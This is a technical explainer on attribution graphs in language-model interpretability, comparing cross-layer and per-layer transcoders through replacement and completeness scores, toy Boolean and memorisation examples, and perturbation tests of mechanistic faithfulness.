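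For the sum 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's attribution graph has separate paths for the approximate size of the answer and for its last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 promotes answers ending in 5.

The sum also shows how narrow a graph is. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, with collaborators from five organisations, replicated and extended the method in *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025). They describe attribution graphs as execution traces, which can show how a model adds two particular numbers but not how it adds in general. They also warn that transcoders can break up geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models arrange numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometry, but in attribution graphs addition appears as a set of lookup tables.

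### Two scores for a graph

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than unexplained error. The *replacement score* is the share of influence on the output that traces back through features to the prompt's tokens. The remaining influence starts at error nodes. The *completeness score*, which is more lenient, is the average share of a node's incoming influence that does not come directly from error nodes, with nodes weighted by their influence on the output.

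Suppose error nodes supply 20% of the input to every node. The completeness score is then 0.8, regardless of path length. The replacement score is $0.8^2 = 0.64$ if every path from token to output has two links, and $0.8^4 = 0.41$ if every path has four.

The same damage can therefore change the scores by very different amounts. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a fact stored in a model but kept the CLT trained on the unedited version. On prompts about the edited fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3 and the median completeness score by only about 0.06.

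Ameisen and colleagues report a replacement score of 0.61 for the 10-million-feature CLT and 0.37 for PLTs with the same number of features. The completeness scores are much closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. The average path length from token to output is 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the PLTs.

These numbers seem to describe single examples, not averages over a test set. The paper lists the path lengths beside graphs for an analogy about capital cities, and the scores beside graphs for "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Separate plots show averages over a dataset of 260 prompts. According to the paper, those averages also favour CLTs, and switching from PLTs to CLTs improved the scores more than any other change.

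Shorter paths may account for most of the gap in replacement scores. If every node had the average completeness, paths of about 2.2 links would give the CLT's score ($0.80^{2.2} \approx 0.61$), and paths of 4 links would give the PLTs' score ($0.78^4 \approx 0.37$). These are close to the reported path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7, although those come from a different prompt. The calculation is rough because real graphs mix paths of many lengths, but it suggests that the CLT explains each step about as well as the PLTs do and scores higher because it has fewer steps. How much this advantage matters depends on whether the model really uses the shorter paths.

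Later work gives averages for public models. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains several CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base and scores each on the same 100 prompts. The *CLT-Forge* paper (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open-source library for training CLTs, reports approximate values for two smaller models.

| Model | Dictionary | Replacement | Completeness | Basis |
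|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | CLT, 10 million features | 0.61 | 0.80 | one prompt |
| 18-layer research model | PLTs, 10 million features | 0.37 | 0.78 | the same prompt |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | best CLT, 1.2 million features | 0.617 | 0.902 | average of 100 prompts |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | CLTs | about 0.8 | about 0.95 | approximate overall values |

The table can't be used to rank the CLTs across models because the prompts and the numbers of active features differ. Zhuo and colleagues' own comparison is better controlled. One CLT activated exactly 10 features at each of the 36 layers, while another activated the same total of 360 without a fixed number per layer. Removing the per-layer limit lowered the unexplained variance only slightly, from 27.6% to 27.1%, but raised the replacement score from 0.577 to 0.617. Most of the middle layers, which are hardest to reconstruct,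 then received 12 to 14 features, and the last layer received fewer than one on average. Some early layers received more features than their reconstruction difficulty would suggest, probably because early features can write to every later layer. This bias may affect how faithful CLT circuits are.

A JumpReLU CLT left much more variance unexplained (32.2%) than the CLT with a fixed 10 features per layer, but had a higher replacement score (0.589). Zhuo and colleagues attribute the higher score to its larger number of active features (452 per token), which gives influence more routes through the graph. A high replacement score can therefore come partly from using more features.

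Pruning lowers the scores, because removed nodes count as errors. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. Keeping enough nodes to cover 95% of the influence raised the count to 236 and the score to 0.87. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's collaboration found that training and pruning should both contribute to making a graph small. They suggest training a dictionary with roughly 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

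Neither score measures how well the replacement model works on its own. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) therefore treats the replacement score as a measure of reconstruction. To judge the replacement model as a whole, it compares that model's top choices with the original model's and uses KL divergence to measure how far apart their predicted probabilities are.

When researchers in the Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath collaboration trained GPT-2 transcoders further to match the original model's output, the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score got slightly worse, falling from 0.723 to 0.705.

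### Copenhagen and Denmark

Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". In the PLT graph for this prompt, one path of length seven consists entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The CLT graph replaces them all with features at layer 1.

The model may repeat itself like this to keep "Copenhagen" readable. In many models, including this one, the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and normalisation then makes older information relatively weaker, so the model has to write "Copenhagen" again with a larger magnitude. If the seven features do nothing else, merging them loses little. It also prevents one kind of failure, because a researcher following a chain of seven features has to stop if the dictionary lacks any one of them.

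In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through the later layers. The CLT graph does not show this feedback. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the original model has this feedback, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful here.

A CLT can hide the feedback without making any reconstruction error. Suppose the MLP at layer 10 writes 2 units of "Copenhagen", one because of the earlier Copenhagen signal and one because of a Denmark signal from layer 5. If the two signals always occur together in the training text, a layer-1 feature can learn to write both units itself, and the reconstruction is perfect. If we then remove the Denmark signal at layer 5, the original model writes 1 unit at layer 10, but the CLT still predicts 2 because its layer-1 feature still writes both.

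The PLT graph may not be the correct one, since PLTs are also learned approximations. The two replacement models disagree in this example, and only an experiment on the original model could settle which is right, such as weakening "Denmark" in the middle layers and checking whether "Copenhagen" becomes weaker later on. The path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 almost certainly come from this same capital-city prompt, so some of the CLT's apparent simplicity may come from leaving out the feedback.

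### Are cross-layer features worth the cost?

In a model with $L$ layers, a CLT has about $L/2$ times as many decoder weights as PLTs with the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours to train on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version about 3,800 hours. But CLTs need fewer features to perform as well as PLTs, and with equal training compute, they found CLTs better on some measures and comparable on others.

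The replications also found an advantage for CLTs, but it appears smaller. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, CLTs generally had better replacement scores than PLTs, even with the same number of parameters, but the researchers call PLTs "not dramatically worse". Skip transcoders, which had looked promising in Paulo and colleagues' results, reduced reconstruction error on GPT-2 without significantly improving the replacement score, perhaps because their linear map passes on errors from earlier layers. A CLT variant that shares decoder weights to reduce the number of parameters did no better than PLTs of the same size. Adding a skip connection made this variant about as good as a full CLT with the same number of parameters.

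In an image model, CLTs had no clear advantage. Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, replaced the MLPs of a 12-layer CLIP model with transcoders and measured how well it still classified pictures. The model divides each picture into patches and uses one token for each patch and one summary token for the whole picture. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly when transcoders replaced all 12 MLPs.

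| Dataset | Original model | PLTs, summary token only | CLT, summary token only | PLTs, all tokens | CLT, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 61.7 | 53.9 | 51.1 |
| COCO | 43.1 | 43.2 | 43.4 | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.4 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 70.1 | 68.9 |

The CLT did slightly better when it replaced the MLPs only for the summary token and slightly worse when it replaced them for every token. In a version of the model with smaller patches, each layer's reconstruction for patch tokens came mostly from that layer's own features, so the ability to write to later layers helped little there. The comparison covers only the model's answers, so it doesn't test the main argument for CLTs in language models, which is that their graphs are shorter or easier to read.

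Outside researchers can now make these comparisons. The open library Circuit Tracer computes graphs from either kind of transcoder, and by 2025 people had made over 7,000 attribution graphs on the website Neuronpedia. With *CLT-Forge*, Draye and colleagues trained a CLT with about a million features on Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours, using eight H100 GPUs. Compression reduced the storage needed for the model's activations during training from about 20 terabytes to about 4. Zhuo and colleagues released their Qwen3-8B-Base CLT and made each training step 2.9 times faster by computing only with the active features.

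*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) extends attribution graphs to explain the score of a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the model's activations. The graph traces what made the concept detectable, rather than what made a token likely.

### Why the model attends where it does

Freezing attention patterns makes the edges linear, but it can also remove the part of the computation that most needs explaining. For example, one prompt mentions visits to "Aunt Sally" and breaks off in the next sentence, just after a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues it with "Sally". The attribution graph has strong edges from features on the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", which show that the model repeated the name because it attended to it, but not why it attended to that word rather than another. Researchers had already explained this kind of repetition in small models,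 and Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method could be seen as a step backwards for such cases.

The same problem occurs with multiple-choice questions. When asked when World War II ended, Haiku correctly answers "B", the option for 1945. The graph traces this answer to the letter B in the question but doesn't explain how the model arrived at 1945.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method to cover these cases. A head's *attention score* determines how strongly one position, the query, attends to another, the key. In the basic form of attention, the score is a product of the two residual streams with a fixed matrix $W_{QK}$ between them. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features:

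$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i \sum_j z^q_i\, z^k_j\,\big(d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}.$$

For example, a query feature with activation 2 and a key feature with activation 3 add 3 to the score if their fixed weight is 0.5. The method also records how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph, so researchers know which scores to examine.

In the "Aunt Sally" example, attention works in two steps. Early in the prompt, some heads at "Sally" attend to a title before a name and copy "Aunt" to that position. At the final "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because it is a name, and specifically the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues tested this by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the attention scores in 3 to 10% of the model's heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for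 aunts instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads respond to "correct answer" features on the correct option.

The extension loses some of the advantages of transcoders. The number of possible paths through attention heads between two transcoder features grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by placing SAEs on the residual stream of every layer, so that each edge crosses only one attention layer. But the edges then also pass through ordinary MLPs, so their strengths again depend on the prompt. They tried replacing the attention layers with something like a transcoder, and putting SAEs on attention outputs, but both approaches accumulated too much error.

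The explanation of attention is also incomplete. A head divides its attention among positions, so a high score at one position matters only relative to the others. The method calculates scores for every position, but researchers must search them by hand for features that steer attention away from a position.

Attribution graphs can be simpler when the model uses attention more sparingly. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 trained further so that most of its attention links are zero. In attribution graphs built with CLTs, this model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution. These graphs describe the modified model, which may not work the same way as ordinary GPT-2.

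### Suppressed features and unexplained prompts

Attribution graphs normally show only active features, but a feature can also matter because something kept it inactive. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question, and features for familiar people suppress them. Explaining why the model invents an answer therefore requires knowing why the "can't answer" features stayed inactive.

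The arithmetic also works for inactive features. If the form of a question adds 2 to the pre-activation of a "can't answer" feature and a familiar name subtracts 3, the total is −1 and the feature is off, but we can still calculate both edges. It is hard to know which of tens of millions of inactive features to examine. Ameisen and colleagues found relevant ones by comparing questions about Michael Jordan with questions about an invented "Michael Batkin" and keeping features that were active for at least one of the questions. This method depends on a good guess about which questions to compare. They also suggest a more general search for features that would become active if one other feature were turned off.

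Error nodes can block a trace altogether. In one test, a user asked Haiku to write malware, scrambling the spelling and capitalization of the request, and Haiku refused. Features related to refusal were active where the reply began, but almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. The prompt was very unlike the CLT's training text, so a poor reconstruction is unsurprising. But the problem is not limited to such inputs. In the replications by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath and their collaborators, there were often too many error nodes to trace the circuits that mattered.

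## When a traced circuit differs from the model's own

Error nodes show where an attribution graph is incomplete, but a graph with few error nodes can still describe a computation that the model doesn't perform. This may have happened with the Copenhagen prompt, where the PLT and CLT graphs showed conflicting computations in the middle layers.

*Mechanistic faithfulness* is the degree to which a replacement model uses the same steps as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues measure it by perturbing both models identically and comparing their responses. This is stricter than requiring the right answers. To multiply 17 by 24, one program might add up 24 copies of 17, while another adds 68 (17 × 4) and 340 (17 × 20). Both get 408 and would agree on every other pair of whole numbers, but a description of one program's intermediate results would be wrong for the other.

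### Good scores from different mechanisms

A transcoder can reconstruct an MLP's output almost perfectly without finding the parts that produced it. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time, so each MLP's output is a sum of eight known vectors. They then trained a transcoder on the middle layer with 8,192 features, 8 of them active at a time. Its normalised reconstruction error was only 0.01, but when they paired each neuron's output vector with the most similar feature, the average cosine similarity was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees.

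That average counts rare neurons as much as common ones, although missing a rare neuron hardly affects the error. The transcoder may therefore have scored above 0.709 on the most common neurons. Its average was still higher than an SAE's, which was 0.465.

Matching the model's final output is an even weaker test. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained transcoders for a four-layer model to reproduce its predictions rather than each MLP's output. During training, some transcoders received clean inputs from the original model, while others received inputs containing the errors of earlier transcoders. This difference would hardly matter if each transcoder copied its MLP exactly. The table shows how much the PLTs raised the model's text-prediction loss when they replaced all four MLPs.

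| Inputs in training | Tested on clean inputs | Tested on inputs with earlier errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.18 at best | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| With earlier errors | about 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

CLTs showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that transcoders trained on inputs with errors learned both to approximate the MLPs and to correct those errors. The failure in the other direction is weaker evidence, since small inaccuracies can build up when transcoders run in sequence. PLTs trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when they replaced a single MLP, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when they replaced all four.

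Ameisen and colleagues train their CLTs to reconstruct every layer's MLP output, which leaves less room for this kind of compensation. But output scores can't show whether this worked. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that matching outputs can only distinguish mechanisms that behave differently. For example, in the image model Chatzoudis and colleagues studied, PLTs and CLTs preserved the classifications about equally well, although only CLT features write across layers.

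### A transcoder that memorises

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, gives a simple example of a transcoder that learns the wrong mechanism. The layer it has to imitate takes the absolute value of each coordinate of its input, using two ReLU neurons per coordinate:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i).$$

When Olah trained a transcoder on random sparse inputs, it found this solution almost exactly. He then made 5% of the training examples identical. The repeated input was $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, \dots, 0)$, and the transcoder learned an additional feature for it, which contributes

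$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b).$$

Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the repeated input, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature's activation is 1 and it outputs $p$, the correct answer. On $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$, the ReLU receives −1 and the feature is inactive. The memorised solution needs only one active feature for the repeated input, while the correct solution needs three, so the sparsity penalty favours memorisation. The features for the three separate coordinates therefore shift so that they are no longer active on $p$.

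The difference appears when the input changes slightly. If the first coordinate falls to 0.9, the real layer returns $(0.9, 1, 1)$, with zeros elsewhere. The memorised feature's activation falls to $2.9 - 2 = 0.9$, so the feature returns $(0.9, 0.9, 0.9)$. Its single activation scales all three coordinates together, although the layer handles each independently.

A memorised feature would be accurate if the model itself had memorised the input, as language models do with some texts. In the toy model, only the transcoder had memorised the input. Memorised features became more common as repetition or the sparsity penalty increased, and their prevalence depended on the product of the two.

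An SAE doesn't carry quite this risk. Olah argues that SAE features only describe what a layer's activations contain, so a set of features that explains the activations is a valid description even if the model's computation is hard to follow in those terms. A transcoder also describes how the layer turns its input into its output, and that description can be false.

### Comparing slopes

Olah's proposed remedy is to compare how the two layers respond to small changes. The *Jacobian* of a layer is a table of slopes that gives the change in each output per unit change in each input. For the first three coordinates, the Jacobians at the repeated input are

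$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

*Jacobian matching* adds the sum of squared differences between the two tables to the training loss. Here the tables differ by 1 in six places, so the sum is 6. Calculating the full tables for a large model would take a lot of compute, but the sum can be estimated by nudging the input in random directions. If the nudge is in the direction $(1, -1, 0)$, the real layer's output changes by the same amounts, but the memorised feature doesn't respond because the coordinates still add up to 3.

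In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, but the features for the three coordinates remained slightly distorted. A transcoder can also exploit the sparsity penalty by learning features that have steep slopes but are barely active. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.99)$ is only 0.01 when $x$ is 1, but its slope there is 1. An L1 penalty barely affects such a feature, but a tanh penalty discourages it more.

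A perfect match may not be desirable. If a model spreads one concept over ten neurons that also represent other things, Olah expects the model's Jacobian to contain one strong response for the concept and nine weak ones for the other things. The weak responses are side effects of superposition, and copying them would make the transcoder more complicated without explaining anything. Olah describes this work as very preliminary.

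*Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* (Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, July 2025) used the same comparison to measure faithfulness in Anthropic's 18-layer research model. The cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP's appeared to get worse as the transcoders grew larger. The number of active features also limits the match, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to changes in at most 50 independent directions, while the MLP can respond in many more. If Olah is right about superposition, some of those missing responses don't matter, so a low similarity can exaggerate the problem. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that transcoders in Gemma 3 models also trailed sparse sets of the models' own neurons by 0.1 to 0.2 in late layers.

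### Two steps become one

Olah's transcoder misrepresents what happens inside one layer. But each transcoder has to reproduce the real MLP's output after a single nonlinear step, so the traced circuit as a whole can't differ very much from the model's own. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every operation, which would probably make them the same algorithm.

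A CLT has more freedom. It also has to reconstruct every MLP's output, but it can do so from features at any earlier layer. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows that a CLT can use this freedom to leave out a step completely. The researchers built a model that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), which is true when exactly one of a and b is true and exactly one of c and d is true. Each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. They set the weights by hand, so the correct circuit is known. Layer 0 has four neurons:

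$$\begin{aligned} e &= \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - 1), & f &= \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - 1),\\ g &= \mathrm{ReLU}(c - d - 1), & h &= \mathrm{ReLU}(d - c - 1). \end{aligned}$$

Layer 1 combines their results in a single neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1).$$

| a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | i | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | both pairs differ |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | only a and b differ |
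| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | neither pair differs |

Each of the nine values has its own place in the residual stream, so there is no superposition. The researchers trained a PLT and a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available per layer. Both reconstructed the MLP outputs perfectly.

The PLT recovered both steps. Its layer-1 features read only e, f, g and h, and were active only when the answer was true. With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT had no active features in layer 1 and used eight features in layer 0 as a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate results and the final answer. The other four detected when a pair did not differ and set the corresponding intermediate results to zero.

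One ReLU is enough to recognise a whole input. For example,

$$t = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3)$$

is 1 for the input in the first row of the table and 0 for the other 15. If we ignore the rescaling that the researchers applied to the activations, a feature like this could write $e = 1$ and $h = 1$ to layer 0's output and $i = 1$ to layer 1's. The CLT's graph would then have links from the inputs straight to the answer, and none from the intermediate results. In the actual model, layer 1 needs those intermediate results, and the calculation failed when the researchers cut the connection between the layers.

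### Why skipping a step is cheap

The sparsity penalty encourages this. Ameisen and colleagues' penalty depends on the length of all of a feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, which is

$$\sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert d^\ell\rVert^2}.$$

If a feature writes to nine layers with a vector of length 1 at each, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{9} = 3$. If nine separate features each write to one layer instead, the lengths of their vectors add up to 9. Extending the existing feature to a tenth layer adds only 0.16 to its length, while using a new feature for that layer adds 1 to the total.

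When features are strongly active, the tanh function further reduces the single feature's penalty relative to that of the separate features. If all activations and the constant $c$ are 1, the single feature's penalty is $\tanh(3) \approx 0.995$, and the nine separate features have a total penalty of $9\tanh(1) \approx 6.9$. A TopK CLT doesn't penalize additional decoder vectors, since it limits only the number of active features.

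In the Boolean model, layer 0 needs active features anyway to reconstruct e, f, g and h. For the first input in the table, separate features for e, h and i would have a total decoder length of 3, while one lookup feature that writes all three values has a length of $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$.

The discount makes CLTs useful when a concept just persists, because one feature can replace a chain of copies. But the loss doesn't distinguish a copy from a new step. A shortcut usually needs many features to cover all the possible inputs, which should discourage it, and a lookup table for real language would be far larger than one for the toy model's 16 inputs. So it's not obvious from the toy model how often CLTs skip steps in language models.

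### Signs of skipping in language models

The researchers looked for signs of skipping in GPT-2 small. They trained a CLT and a set of PLTs with 10,000 features per layer on 100 million tokens, aiming for an average of 12 to 15 active features per layer. The PLTs had a similar number of active features at every layer, but in the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many as later layers. They trained the PLTs jointly, with one loss for all layers, so joint training alone doesn't explain the difference.

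The penalty argument predicts this result, but we would also expect it if the CLT were only merging copies, because a concept that appears early and persists would then need a feature only in an early layer. The result shows that CLTs shift their features towards early layers, but leaves open how many real steps disappear in the process.

One study compared attribution graphs from publicly available transcoders for Gemma-2-2B on 60 prompts, or 45 according to a figure caption. For each graph, it added up the positive links by the layer of their source feature. With per-layer transcoders (PLTs), the total grew roughly in proportion to depth. With the cross-layer transcoder (CLT), nearly all of it came from layers 0 and 1.

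Part of this gap is due to how links are counted. If a CLT feature reads at layer 0 and writes at layer 20, its influence counts towards layer 0. The two kinds of transcoder also came from different developers, so differences in training may have contributed.

#### A licence that the model has memorised

The most detailed example is the MIT License, a standard text included in much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with near certainty. The two kinds of transcoder suggest very different explanations for this prediction.

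In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word. One group promotes forms of "sell", such as "sold" and "selling". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. In this graph, the model appears to use general knowledge of grammar and add a small memorised correction for this licence.

The CLT graph also has a feature that promotes "sell", and another that is active on the commas in this list of verbs. Both connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that identify individual tokens or are always active. The graph has no counterpart to the features for present-tense verbs. It suggests that the model has simply memorised the sequence.

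The researchers checked whether the present-tense features were real by generating 20 new prompts with lists of verbs and 20 without. The features were active where expected in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the other prompts. When the researchers steered the features to −0.7 times their usual strength, the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". Steering had a similar effect on a made-up licence, which the model can't have memorised.

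This is good evidence that the features influence verb forms in general, but weaker evidence about how the model completes the MIT License, since pushing a feature to a negative value can change a prediction that didn't depend on that feature. Setting the feature to zero would be a more relevant test. The CLT may also have missed this concept for an ordinary reason, such as having too few features.

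### Could the CLT be right?

The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct circuit for the licence. The model may really have memorised it in its early layers, in which case the CLT is accurate and the grammatical steps are artefacts of the PLTs. Olah's example shows that a single-layer transcoder, too, can misrepresent a computation. By his argument, frequently repeated texts such as licences should produce memorised features.

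Researchers could train a CLT on Korznikov and colleagues' story model, whose neurons are known at every layer, and check whether neurons that matter for a prediction have counterparts in the graph. The published comparison covers only dictionaries for a single layer.

Even if an incorrect circuit matters only when it makes incorrect predictions on new inputs, the toy lookup table would fail that test. Suppose $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$, and $c = d = 1$. The original model computes $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 1) = 2$ and then $i = \mathrm{ReLU}(2 - 1) = 1$. Four lookup features of the same form as $t$ would all be 0, so the table would output 0 instead of 1. The researchers had not tested their trained CLT on inputs like this.

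They reply that faithfulness requires more than agreement on new inputs, since two methods of multiplication can give the same answers through different steps. How much this distinction matters depends on what the circuit is for. If we only want to predict the model's answers, a circuit that uses different steps will do as long as its predictions are correct. But to find out whether the model works through a problem or recalls the answer, or to change one step of its reasoning, we need to know which steps it uses.

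### Cutting the link between layers

In a more direct test, the researchers remove an earlier layer's contribution from a later MLP's input but leave it in the residual stream for everything else. For the first input in the Boolean table, removing e and h from layer 1's input changes the model's answer to $\mathrm{ReLU}(0 - 1) = 0$. The CLT would still predict 1, because its layer-0 feature writes the answer directly.

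If two layers compute parts of the same concept in parallel, the later one doesn't need the earlier one's result, so the concept should remain when the link between them is cut. If the later layer instead turns the earlier one's result into a new concept, cutting the link should remove that concept. The researchers call this test the cleanest way to tell the two cases apart.

A third possibility is that a layer reads a concept and writes it again to keep it strong, as may happen with the chain of Copenhagen features. Cutting the link would then weaken the concept even though the link adds no new step. Comparing what the later layer reads with what it writes helps identify such cases.

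| What the later layer does | Effect of cutting the link | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Computes part of the same concept in parallel | little change | a similar direction |
| Repeats the concept to keep it strong | the concept becomes weaker | a similar direction |
| Uses the concept to compute a new one | the new concept disappears | a different direction |

Comparing directions isn't completely reliable, because the features in Anthropic's crosscoders often changed direction between layers. The test is also harder in a language model than in the Boolean model, where each value has its own place in the stream. When concepts overlap, removing one from an MLP's input also disturbs others.

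### Anthropic's perturbation tests

Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs on the 18-layer model using 20 prompts. They ablated every feature in each graph and compared the size of the resulting changes in later features' activations with the influence that the graph predicted. The Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, was 0.72. Few pairs of features had a strong predicted influence but no measured effect, or the reverse.

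A correlation of 0.72 is fairly high, but both measures ignore signs, so it doesn't test whether an effect is positive or negative. Some of the agreement is also nearly guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C promoting a word. The direct effect of A on B follows from the same decoder and encoder vectors that the researchers used to draw the link, so ablating A with attention frozen is almost certain to confirm it. Only the later effects, on C and the word, test whether the original model continues as the graph predicts.

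Ablating a CLT's own features can also miss a skipped step. In the Boolean example, subtracting the lookup feature's contribution to layer 0 removes both e and h. The original model's layer 1 then computes 0, as the CLT graph predicts. The wrong circuit passes this test because the test never removes e or h alone, and the CLT in this example has no feature whose ablation would do that.

Ameisen and colleagues' broader test doesn't have this limitation. They perturbed the local replacement model and the original model at a single token, either by changing an earlier feature or by adding an arbitrary direction to the residual stream, and compared the resulting changes in the two models' internal states. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The lowest possible error at a similarity of 0.8 is $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$, so the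 sizes of the changes were about right and most of the error came from their direction.

The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. For larger dictionaries, the directions became slightly less accurate and the sizes much less accurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the sizes become less accurate because the local replacement model holds its normalisation scales fixed, while the original model adjusts them. The graphs therefore predict the effects of a change better within a few layers than many layers later.

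The PLTs did about as well as the CLTs, with broadly the same similarity scores. The PLTs' errors were lower one layer after the perturbation but grew slightly faster in the largest dictionaries. These results give no sign that CLTs have the lower overall faithfulness one might expect from the Boolean model. But averages over many perturbations could hide a few important skipped steps.

Individual circuits often passed their tests, which were less demanding, even though the overall match was poor at greater depth. The researchers usually changed whole groups of similar features, checked only whether the effects went in the expected direction, and tried several layers before choosing the one with the largest effect. They also often had to use unrealistically strong interventions. In the circuit for the acronym "DAG", setting the features for the letter A to −1 times their usual activation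 had little effect on the prediction, and they saw an effect only at −5 times.

### Possible fixes

The simplest proposal is to penalize a CLT feature separately for each layer it writes to, as Anthropic's original crosscoders did. Writing to nine layers would then incur a penalty of 9 instead of 3. A researcher who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over layers. The range of decoder lengths also grew, which made the tanh penalty harder to adjust.

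The tanh function may explain the small effect. If the activation and the constant $c$ are both 1, raising the total length from 3 to 9 raises the penalty only from 0.995 to almost exactly 1. The change matters only for weakly active features or with a smaller constant. Even without the tanh, separate penalties would not fully remove the incentive in the Boolean model, because a lookup feature would have a penalty of $\sqrt{2} + 1 \approx 2.41$, compared with 3 for separate features.

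Another option is to let each feature write only to nearby layers. In an 80-layer model, a full CLT needs decoders for 3,240 pairs of layers. If features can write only to their own layer and the next five, the number falls to 465, so training would take much less compute. This would rule out long jumps, but a CLT could still skip a step within the permitted range, as it does in the two-layer Boolean model. The researchers also suggest penalising uneven numbers of active features across layers, although this could force the CLT to create features for layers that do little. They also suggest rewarding features that follow the activity of real neurons. They had not systematically tested any of these ideas.

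Some researchers want to replace transcoders altogether. In the mixtures that Lindsey and colleagues propose, each active unit applies a small matrix to the residual stream instead of writing in a fixed direction:

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\, U_t V_t\, x .$$

The function $\phi$ determines whether unit $t$ is active, and $U_t V_t$ is the unit's matrix. One unit can therefore handle a family of related inputs, where a transcoder would need a separate feature for each. At the same L0, the mixtures matched the MLP's Jacobian substantially better than transcoders did. But the mixtures are harder to trace, because a unit's output direction depends on its input. Researchers have to add SAE features before and after each mixture and label the links between them with the units involved. Some of those labels explain little, such as a "France" unit that connects a "France" feature to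 a "Paris" feature.

Bushnaq and colleagues split up the model's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces and learn which pieces matter for each input. Training switches the unimportant pieces partly on or off in many combinations while requiring the output to stay roughly the same. This discourages lookup tables, because a piece that existed only to produce the answer for one input would disrupt the output for other inputs when switched on.

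In the test that exposed the compensating transcoders, this method raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 whether or not the inputs contained earlier errors. The best transcoders did better under the conditions they were trained for, but much worse under others. The pieces are still not fully reliable. A search for harmful combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces produced a KL divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40 after 320. The four-layer model, which has 67 million parameters, is the largest the researchers have decomposed this way.

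## Sparser connections and the model's own neurons

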